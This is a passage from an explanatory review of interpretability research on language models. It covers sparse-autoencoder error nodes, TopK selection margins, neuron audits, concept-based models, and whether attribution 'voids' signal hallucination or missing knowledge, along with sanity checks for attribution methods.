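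Part of the remainder may have a structure that single directions can't express well. Engels and colleagues cite earlier findings of circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, and of "onion-like" features in small recurrent networks that don't fit in any linear subspace. Such structure is a property of the model, but a longer list of directions would describe it poorly.

### Whether the model uses the error

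Replacing an activation with its reconstruction makes a model's predictions worse. Engels and colleagues did this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear part therefore affects the model's predictions, even if nobody can say what it represents.

A rise in the prediction loss doesn't show that the error contains meaningful information, because almost any disturbance can raise it. Gurnee (2024) found that reconstruction errors did more damage than random changes of the same size, and called them pathological. According to Engels and colleagues, two later studies instead compared the errors with changes that pointed along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. The extra damage is therefore weak evidence about the errors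 themselves.

Patching gives more direct evidence. In preliminary experiments on subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, copying in errors from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number raised the logit of the other verb form, which suggests that those errors carried information about the prompt. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream also damaged the circuit much more than removing those in the MLP and attention layers, but this is weaker evidence because later layers may just respond badly to unfamiliar input.

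Some of the error can also be traced. For one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B, features from the preceding components predicted up to about 10% of the total error. A graph could in principle include these links, but most of the error would still be untraced.

### Features just below the cutoff

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) identifies a void caused by the selection rule. A TopK autoencoder computes a score for every feature, keeps the $k$ highest positive scores as coefficients, and sets all other coefficients to zero. A feature just below the cutoff gets no credit, however small the gap.

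Take a dictionary with three features that keeps the top two. A researcher zeroes a feature in the layer below, which slightly changes two of the scores:

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | Standard graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

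The score of C rises by only 0.04, but its coefficient jumps from 0 to 0.99. A standard attribution graph misses this because it keeps the set of selected features fixed. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds each feature's predicted change to its score and selects the top $k$ again. (A feature's margin is how far its score must move to enter or leave the selection.) In this example, the margin graph predicts all three coefficients correctly.

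Li tested five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, each covering two neighbouring layers of a Pythia model with 70 or 160 million parameters. In 74–89% of cases, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the squared size of the change in coefficients. On the main pair, recomputing the selection reduced the median prediction error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

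Milder interventions cause less trouble. When Li reduced a feature by a tenth instead of removing it, the selection changed in only 19–25% of cases, and both graphs had errors of 0.02 or less.

In another comparison, on the same two layers of a Pythia model, the standard graph had an error of 0.794 with TopK autoencoders but only 0.075 with autoencoders that keep every positive score. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the autoencoders. They may differ in more than the selection rule, but with the second kind, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change, because their coefficients grow smoothly from zero instead of jumping. The JumpReLU rule in Anthropic's transcoders also has a threshold and can produce the same kind of jump, but Li did not measure it.

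The selection also depends on chance. Li trained autoencoders on the same layers with different random seeds and tried to express one autoencoder's graph in terms of another's features. Using all of the second autoencoder's features recovered 85% of the graph (measured by squared size), but using only the selected ones recovered 47%. Most of the lost part lay just below the cutoff. Adding back the closest tenth of the unselected features recovered 73% of the loss, while a random tenth recovered 11%. Two researchers could therefore find different voids in the same model if they trained their autoencoders with different seeds.

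### Why better coefficients predicted the output less well

Li next tested whether the margin graph better predicted the model's behavior, again on subject-verb agreement. The quantity to predict was the change in the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. Li inserted each graph's predicted coefficients into the model, kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, and ran the remaining layers.

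Over 4,893 interventions, the average prediction error was 0.146 logits for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, so the margin graph did worse than this baseline even though its coefficients were more accurate.

The three-feature example shows how this can happen. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the features' orthogonal directions, and suppose the activation contains each direction in proportion to that feature's score.

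| | Selected features | Error | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $5a + 1.00b$ | $0.95c$ | $5a + 1.00b + 0.95c$ |
| After | $5a + 0.99c$ | $0.96b$ | $5a + 0.96b + 0.99c$ |
| Margin graph with old error | $5a + 0.99c$ | $0.95c$ | $5a + 1.94c$ |
| Standard graph with old error | $5a + 0.96b$ | $0.95c$ | $5a + 0.96b + 0.95c$ |

The full activation barely changes, because C replaces B among the selected features while B replaces C in the error, and these two large changes almost cancel. The margin graph correctly predicts the change in the selected features, but the test leaves out the change in the error, so the patched activation contains $c$ twice and $b$ not at all. The standard graph does not predict the swap, so its patched activation ends up close to the true one.

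In the real autoencoders, the features that entered or left produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's activation, and the change in the error cancelled the excess. The output test covers only one task and one pair of autoencoders on a very small model, but the cancellation occurred on all five public pairs.

The problem gets worse over longer paths. Li predicted the effect of an intervention two layers later by converting the predicted change into features after the first layer. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. It was 0.053 when the prediction kept the whole activation vector until the end.

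In the example, the error consists entirely of features that are already in the dictionary. An error node can therefore hide a feature that already has a name, and that part of the void is an artefact of the method. It's unknown how much of the error in large models arises this way.

Running the model again is simpler and often faster than using the margin graph when a researcher only needs the new coefficients. On one graphics processor, 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds with exact runs and 10.3 with the margin graph. The graph is more useful for understanding which features an intervention switches on or off.

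### Reading neurons without a dictionary

A graph made of neurons would have no MLP error nodes. Researchers turned to dictionaries instead because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had mostly misread these neurons.

A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counts neuron "poles". A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, either positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures on the Substack thezvi.

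The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped contours. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases make the new label more convincing than one that only fits cats and cars.

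Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mixture to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from its existing ones. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another mostly responded to "pr" but also to seemingly random strings in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded these strings, he found that they contained "pr" words.

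He also returned to GPT-2 XL, where his earlier project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in 2023. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Mowshowitz warns against comparing the 1.7% directly with the 90%. The two figures come from different models, and the tools have also changed.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Several of the essay's examples still look mixed to him. The "do it yourself" neuron illustrates the difficulty, since it responds to spelling in one case and to meaning in another, and whether these count as one job depends on how broadly a job is defined. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that a neuron's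 label may not reveal what it does in combination with other neurons.

The audit also counts neurons rather than measuring their influence on outputs, so its 2–4% is not comparable with the 20–60% of influence that starts at error nodes in attribution graphs. A neuron can have a clear main function and still affect many outputs through weaker activity that its label doesn't cover. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison also gives mixed evidence, since many transcoder features were near copies of neurons, but transcoders represented narrow phrases far better.

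If Cammarata is right, much of the unnamed part comes from the dictionary, and error nodes contain neuron activity that researchers could have read directly. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) contrasts this with a remark by Chris Olah of Anthropic that a large part of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". It also cautions that Cammarata could be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about what follows. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper.

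### Models built from named concepts

Researchers can also train a model to use named concepts from the start. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, the diffusion model with a trained [MASK] baseline. Between the transformer and the output layer, they inserted a module that splits each final vector into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of known concepts, which have human-readable labels. An automated system marked where these concepts, over 33,000 in all, occur in more than a trillion tokens of training text. The second part, $\hat{u}$, comes from about three times as many unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts do not reproduce. The output layer is linear, so every logit splits exactly into the same three parts.

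Madsen and colleagues measure how much the concepts explain by adding the absolute contributions of the known and unknown parts, then dividing by the total for those two parts and the residual. This share was 85.1% after pretraining, 87.6% after a second stage of training, and 89.3% after instruction tuning, so the residual made up 11–15%.

The unnamed share is probably larger, because the measure counts unknown concepts as explained. Suppose the known concepts add 2 to a logit, the unknown ones add 6, and the residual subtracts 1. The measure counts $8/9$, or 89%, as explained, although the known concepts supply only $2/9$, or 22%.

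The names are also imperfect. A language model rated how well each known concept's label matches the words the concept promotes, and the average after instruction tuning was 3.8 out of 5. Instruction tuning also increased the statistical overlap between known and unknown concepts, so credit was less cleanly divided between the named and unnamed parts, even though their combined share rose.

This decomposition covers only the last step of the computation. It can show that a concept raised the logit of a word, but tracing how the earlier transformer layers activated that concept requires another method.

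It's not clear whether the residual would disappear in a larger model. Madsen and colleagues fitted two curves to results from smaller models. The curve based on training compute approaches a concept share of 100%, but it predicted 91.5% for Steerling-8B, which reached 87.6% after the second stage. The curve that treats model size and training data separately levels off at about 86%.

Removing the residual entirely would have made the concept share 100% by construction. But in a trial on a smaller model, removing it reduced capability enough that the residual was kept. It seems to carry information that the model needs and the concepts don't capture.

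The module takes up only about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect that share to fall below 1% at the largest scales if the concept library stays the same size. How much it lowers performance is harder to determine. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on another set of six, while five other models scored between 27.9% and 55.4%.

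These gaps are not all due to the concepts. The other models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, and Steerling-8B's pretraining data contained little mathematics or code. In a more controlled comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the module on the same data. They found a small, fixed shift in the curve relating performance to compute, and no sign that the module hurts performance more at larger scales. However, the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest of these models, which distorts the fitted curves. An 8-billion-parameter version without the module would give a clearer estimate of how much the module reduces performance.

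## Does a void mean that the model does not know?

When an attribution method finds no source for an answer, it is tempting to conclude that the model made the answer up. This conclusion depends on three premises:

- The method would have found a source if one existed.
- The right sources were eligible for credit.
- Voids are more common when the model lacks the relevant knowledge than when it has it.

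A saturated gradient or a duplicate source can hide a real contribution, and a method that scores only the prompt can't attribute the output to a fact stored in the weights.

An experiment by Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, shows how a void can occur even when a model knows the answer. They paired questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with unrelated photos and gave both to Gemma 3 4B, a model that processes images and text. The trace showed almost no connection between the image and the answer, and blanking out the highest-scoring parts of the image barely changed the answer's probability. If the trace could credit only the image, the result would be a void, even though the model can recall the answer from its weights.

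### How much a void changes the odds

The premise about frequency matters even when the method works and the sources are right. Take some made-up figures. A model lacks the knowledge for 40% of the questions it answers. Voids occur in 30% of those answers and in 20% of the answers it does know. The chance that an answer with a void is one the model doesn't know is then

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.12}{0.24} = 0.5$$

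A void raises the chance that the model doesn't know the answer only from 40% to 50%. Without a void, the chance is still 37%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 1.5 here. For a void to raise the chance that the model does not know the answer to 90%, voids would have to be 13.5 times as common among answers the model does not know as among answers it knows. If voids were more common among answers it knows, a void would be evidence that the model does know.

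### Knowing is different from answering correctly

To measure these rates, researchers need to know on which side of the model's knowledge boundary each question falls. This is the line between what the model can reliably answer from its weights and what it cannot. Checking whether one answer is correct doesn't settle the matter, as the four states described in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) show:

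| | Model has the knowledge | Model lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Response reflects this | Gives the answer | Admits that it doesn't know |
| Response does not reflect this | Fails to give the answer | Makes up an answer |

A void is supposed to identify the cases in the right-hand column. But most tests of the idea sort answers only into correct and wrong, so they group failures to use knowledge the model has with invented answers.

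### Does credit spread out when a model is wrong?

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) ran the most direct test in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*. They defined a hallucination as a factually wrong answer, and expected a model to rely on a few important words when it answers correctly and on many words when it hallucinates. Attribution entropy should then be higher for wrong answers.

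One pair of examples fits this prediction. The open model Falcon-40B correctly named Malta as the island where the resort town of Sliema is, with the credit concentrated on "town" and "island". When asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, it answered "Robert the Bruce" instead of William Wallace, with the credit spread across the question. But even the first map is odd, because "Sliema" is the word that identifies the island.

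Snyder and colleagues then tested six models with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters. They used general trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and three sets of questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, a rule that matched human judgement in 98 of 100 cases. For each model and dataset, they trained separate detectors on four kinds of signal, all taken at the first token of the response. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

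| Signal | Single datasets | All four datasets combined |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.34–0.68 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Output probabilities | 0.59–0.72 | 0.62–0.72 |
| Attention scores in the last layer | 0.61–0.81 | 0.71–0.79 |
| Hidden activations in the last layer | 0.64–0.80 | 0.71–0.82 |

The attribution-based detectors scored below 0.5 in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and single dataset. Entropy was expected to be higher for wrong answers, but on average it was slightly lower for them on the three single-topic datasets and slightly higher on TriviaQA.

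Some of the low scores are hard to explain by a lack of information alone. The test set for capitals had about 2,000 questions, so a useless detector should almost always score between 0.46 and 0.54. Two of the models scored 0.34 and 0.35. A detector this consistently wrong has found some pattern and applied it backwards, which may indicate a problem in how it was trained or scored.

### An explanation of a line break

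The choice of which output to analyze is a more serious problem. In nearly all responses, the first token was a line break, so integrated gradients measured what led the model to start a new line, not what led it to write "Malta" or "Robert the Bruce" afterwards. A model probably starts a new line for much the same reasons whether or not it knows the answer, so there is little basis for expecting the credit to differ.

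The hidden activations don't have this limitation. By the time the model produces the line break, it has processed the whole question, and a vector with thousands of coordinates can carry information about the coming answer. This may explain why the hidden activations worked and the attributions didn't, even though both came from the same position.

Snyder and colleagues also tried combining the signals over all generated tokens and using the signal from the last token, but neither brought a meaningful improvement. These preliminary experiments only partly answer the objection. The attributions also started from an all-zero baseline, which Madsen and colleagues say a left-to-right model never learns to treat as missing information. The study is therefore good evidence that this measurement does not detect wrong answers, but much weaker evidence about attributions for the answer itself.

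### A positive claim with little support

*DioR* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adopted the same hypothesis and reached a more favourable conclusion. Its system determines when a language model should search for documents. Before the model answers, an "early detector" uses the entropy of the integrated-gradients scores for the question to predict whether the model will hallucinate. If it predicts a hallucination, the system searches first.

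The paper's proof in support of the hypothesis shows only that evenly spread attribution shares have higher entropy than concentrated ones, which is true whatever the shares measure. The paper labels the even case "hallucination" and the concentrated case "non-hallucination", so the proof assumes the link between spread and hallucination that it needs to establish.

The measurements don't establish the link either. They come from Llama 2 7B, for which the researchers built 5,201 examples from Wikipedia. The researchers call the difference between the attribution scores for correct and wrong answers "subtle". They report an AUROC of 0.79 for a second detector, which monitors the text as the model writes it, but no AUROC for the early detector.

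Removing the early detector lowered the main accuracy score by 0.007 to 0.010 on four datasets of about 1,000 questions each, or roughly 7 to 10 questions per dataset. The experiment has no control in which the system searches before answering a randomly chosen set of questions, so the detector's small gain could come from the extra searching rather than from its choice of questions.

It is also unclear what inputs the early detector uses. One definition includes only the attribution entropy, but the training procedure also includes the model's answer and the correct answer, neither of which would be available before the model responds.

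### Wrong answers with concentrated credit

Tests from 2026 showed the opposite pattern, at least inside the model. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for Llama 3 8B Instruct as it answered questions using retrieved documents. They compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers on each of three datasets, all with questions that required combining facts from several passages.

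Graphs for wrong answers had shorter paths and fewer links than graphs for correct answers. They also depended more on a single central token, as measured by PageRank, which scores a node highly if other important nodes link to it. Qwen3 8B showed similar differences. If credit is spread more evenly in correct answers, then an even spread is a reason to trust an answer slightly more.

Part of the difference may come from response length. The model wrote out its reasoning, and a longer response creates a larger graph with room for longer paths and more central tokens. Comparing correct and wrong answers of equal length would help rule this out.

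Many of these errors also occurred when the model had the information it needed but didn't use it. In a further test, the researchers mixed relevant and irrelevant passages in the prompts for 667 questions. They then changed the model's attention weights, mainly to strengthen links within the question and weaken the early influence of the documents. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 correct answers without any new information.

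Damianos and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when Gemma 3 4B answered questions about images. They computed the entropy of activity across the model's internal features for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated responses. It was 3.75 nats for correct responses and 3.71 for hallucinations. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of features, about 42 for correct responses and 41 for hallucinations. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and it is based on how active the features were, not on how much they contributed to the answer.

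A detector that combined this entropy with four other properties of the graph reached an AUROC of 0.68. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) also uses the structure of attribution graphs, to predict whether a single reasoning step is correct. Such detectors learn whatever pattern separates correct from incorrect outputs in their training data, so they can be useful without showing that a void means the model does not know.

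### When the source should have been in the prompt

The inference works better when we know where an answer should come from. Snyder and colleagues took their idea from machine translation, where earlier researchers looked for translations that received little credit from the original sentence. A translation should have the same content as the original, so low credit is suspicious. A trivia question doesn't contain its answer, so low credit on its words is much less informative.

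Answering from retrieved documents resembles the translation case. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defined a hallucination as content inconsistent with the retrieved text, which was assumed to be relevant and correct. It divided the probability of each generated token among seven sources: the question, the retrieved text, earlier generated tokens, the current token, the MLPs, the final normalisation and the initial embedding.

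The method converts the residual stream into word probabilities before and after each component. If the probability of the chosen word rises from 0.30 to 0.50 across an attention block, the block receives a credit of 0.20. The method then splits that credit among the heads, and among tokens according to the attention weights. The scores sum exactly to the final probability, but splitting credit according to attention weights assumes that the weights reflect what each token contributed.

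They averaged the scores separately for nouns, numbers and other parts of speech, and trained a detector on the averages. The detector's AUROC on the main benchmark ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 across five models. In Llama 2 7B, a response was more likely to be a hallucination when the retrieved text contributed little to its nouns. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) describes a related pattern in its heatmaps, where the credit for hallucinated words resembles the credit for linking words.

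Lu and colleagues consider heavy use of the weights a warning sign mainly for names. They expect a large MLP contribution to words like "the" or "of", because a model needs no document to produce them. The final normalisation's contribution to numbers has to be interpreted separately for each model, because a large one indicated a hallucination in Llama 2 7B but a correct response in Llama 2 13B.

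Given these results, low credit on a document suggests only that the model did not base its answer on that document. The model may still have known the answer from training.

Attribution may not be necessary just to detect errors. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, combining the average over a response with the highest value. Across ten models and eight question-answering benchmarks, this method gave the best results among those that need only one run and no access to the model's internals.

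### Tracing "I don't know"

A model that declines to answer because it does not know still computes the words of its reply, and researchers can use an attribution graph to trace those words to their causes. Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a question about which sport Michael Batkin, an invented name, plays. The model apologised and said that it could find no record of such a person.

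The graph for the start of the apology contained two competing paths. In one, features related to sport promoted the name of a sport. The other, stronger path ran through a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says that it lacks information.

Two groups of features activated the "can't answer" features. One group responds to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, which suggests that the model declines by default. The other responds to unfamiliar names.

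Lindsey and colleagues next asked the model about Michael Jordan, and it answered "Basketball". To see why it didn't decline, they traced the "can't answer" features instead of the output. Features specific to Jordan activated others that represent known people and known answers, and these suppressed both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features. The model therefore answers when recognition of the name overrides its default of declining.

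The "known answer" features were inactive for Batkin, so they did not appear in that graph. Only the comparison with Jordan revealed their part in the explanation.

They tested the account by changing the features directly:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes answers "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
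| Jordan's sport | Activate "unfamiliar name" features | Not enough to cause a refusal |

The first two results support the proposed circuit, but the third does not. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

### Where a guess comes from

The same circuit helps explain a real hallucination. When Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that Karpathy did not write. When it was asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, its answer was that it couldn't name one with confidence.

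Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. It had apparently answered because it recognised his name, even though it couldn't recall a paper he had written.

The answer still had causes. Karpathy is known for work on deep learning, and the title belongs to one of the best-known papers in that field. A graph could trace the guess through clearly labeled features for his name, his field and the request for a paper. There might be no void, even though no fact connects Karpathy to that paper.

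The Batkin example shows this more simply. Without conversation formatting, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The words "plays the sport of" make the name of a sport likely whether or not the model knows anything about the person. A method that scores the prompt could attribute much of the output to those words, and the result would look like a successful explanation.

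We can better judge whether an answer reflects knowledge by asking what made the model choose it over similar answers. The phrase "plays the sport of" explains why the model named a sport, but only a learned connection to the person could explain why it named the correct one.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Case studies of a few names don't show how general the mechanism is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied it more systematically in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

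They then searched public sparse autoencoders for features that separate the two groups. Each feature's score was the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, or the reverse for features that detect unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find general features, they chose those with the highest minimum score across the four categories.

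In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature responded to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the best "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, although some titles may have appeared in the data by coincidence.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers asked 100 questions about unknown names in each category. Adding the "unknown" direction to the activations of Gemma 2 2B made it decline almost every time, while adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the "known" direction was added.

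The added vectors were about twice as large as the model's normal activations, so they show what the directions can do but not how much they matter in ordinary use. Better evidence on that comes from another experiment, in which the model declined far less often after the researchers changed its weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

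The model's own statements were less reliable. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. The features could therefore contain information about the limits of the model's knowledge that its answer did not express.

### Less attention to unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues also found a mechanism that could make voids more common when a model lacks knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, the heads that normally extract facts about a name attended much less to unknown names than to known ones. An attribution method that follows information through these heads may therefore attribute less of the output to an unknown name.

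However, adding the "unknown" direction at a *known* name also reduced this attention. The heads read less from the name, but the stored facts remain because the intervention doesn't change the weights. Low credit on the name would here show that the model had not retrieved the fact, even though it could still give the right answer without the added vector.

A second kind of feature predicted errors before the model answered. In the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, the researchers looked for features whose activity just before the answer differed between correct and wrong answers, excluding questions the model declined. The best feature alone detected errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed information, such as statements that a fire's cause "remains under investigation".

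This AUROC of 0.73 is higher than that of any attribution-based detector in Snyder and colleagues' study, although the models and questions were different. The result suggests that a feature representing uncertainty can be more informative than the absence of credit elsewhere. A detector with this score is still far from reliable for a single answer.

### Wrong answers despite knowing

Even a perfect error detector would not show whether a model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated errors caused by ignorance from errors made despite knowing the answer, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each trivia question, they generated the most likely answer and five random samples, using a prompt with three worked examples. They counted the question as known if all six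 attempts contained the correct answer and as unknown if none did, and left out the rest.

They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. The ranges below cover all three models and two datasets.

| New prompt | Known questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4–12% |
| A request for help, written in the style of an invented person | 4–13% |
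| A story, with typing errors, about a weak student taking a hard test | 4–14% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 11–24% |

When instructed to be factual, for example, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The instruction may not be the only cause of such errors, because that prompt also contained one worked example instead of three.

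Simhi and colleagues next added another instruction to be factual, "regardless of any issues in the text", and tested 500 errors of each type. This corrected 9–51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model, dataset and prompt, but only about 1–3% of the errors on unknown ones. The gap supports the distinction between the two types of error, but it doesn't show that the instruction made the models more careful. The researchers had selected known questions that were easy for the models to answer correctly, so almost any change to the prompt might have restored the right answer, and other wordings did work equally well.

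The labels are also imperfect. Each attempt was at most five tokens long and had to contain the exact reference answer, so a question could end up in the unknown group because the model worded the right answer differently. A model could also guess an easy answer six times in a row without having learned the fact. Simhi and colleagues found that different sampling settings produced similar labels, which makes it less likely that chance had a large effect.

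This mixture affects the tests of the spreading hypothesis, because Snyder and colleagues and *DioR* both treated every wrong answer as a hallucination. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions but gets 6 of those wrong, and correctly guesses 2 of the other 40. Of its 44 wrong answers, 6 (14%) concern facts it knows. A signal that perfectly detected ignorance would miss those 6 and flag the 2 correct guesses, and the test would count all 8 as the signal's mistakes.

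On TriviaQA, simple classifiers trained on the models' activations distinguished correct answers, errors on known questions and errors on unknown questions well above chance. But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true. If a model learned a false claim in training, its activity when repeating that claim may look much like its activity when recalling a fact.

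## How can a void be tested for being an artefact?

A void is evidence about a model only if the attribution method would have found a source that existed. Researchers can check this by randomising the model's weights and seeing whether the scores change, by trying the method on a case where the source is known, or by comparing its scores with random ones or with another method's. Each check misses some failures, so it takes several to rule out an artefact.

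### Randomised weights

An attribution map should change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps as they went. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained each model until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a model does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should also differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

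Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, gave almost the same maps even when all the weights were random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

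The outline remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose an image has a bright pixel with a value of 4 and a black one with a value of 0. With trained weights of 2 and 3, gradient times input scores them 8 and 0. With random weights of −1 and 5, it scores them −4 and 0. The bright pixel stands out both times, although its score changes sign. Embeddings have no black background, so this effect is probably weaker in text.

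A researcher can test a void by randomising the model's weights and running the attribution method again on the same prompt. If the scores are equally flat, the method may not be responding to what the model has learned. This result doesn't prove that the void is an artefact, because a trained model that really ignored the prompt could also produce flat scores.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. A method that turned the weights into arbitrary numbers would explain nothing, yet it would pass both checks because its scores would change with the model.

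The test result also depends on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure can have a numerical cause. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of an image model barely changed the attributions from one variant of LRP. According to the paper, numbers grew so large during the backward pass that changes in those layers hardly mattered.

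### Known evidence

A harder test uses a case where the decisive evidence is already known. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2022) describes such a protocol for text classifiers. The researcher plants an artificial shortcut in the training texts, such as a word that determines the label, and confirms that the trained model follows it. A good attribution method should then give that word one of the highest scores.

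Newer tests put the evidence in the prompt. *XU-RS* (2026) uses pairs of questions about fictional conditions, with and without the test result that distinguishes the conditions. It also checks whether the attribution software changes the model's output on the second prompt, since the software runs that prompt with the original prompt's token positions and attention mask (the record of which tokens the model may read). If the output changes, the scores no longer explain the difference between the two prompts as the model normally processes them.

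Arras and colleagues used grammar to supply the known answer. After "The officers that love the skater", the verb should be "smile", not "smiles", because the subject is "officers". They collected about 29,000 natural sentences and used several methods to explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, counting only sentences where the model chose the right verb.

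| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| ALTI-Logit | Not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Saliency | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit also divides the logit among sources, but it doesn't trace the MLPs' contributions back to the tokens. Saliency tied for first on BERT but was only slightly better than random on Llama. If saliency gave the subject a low score on Llama, we would learn almost nothing about whether the model had used it. A method therefore has to pass the test on the type of model that has the void. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families.

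The known answer used to test an attribution method can be wrong. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in the sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to a different verb. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 against those answers, on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, and 0.81 against the correct subjects.

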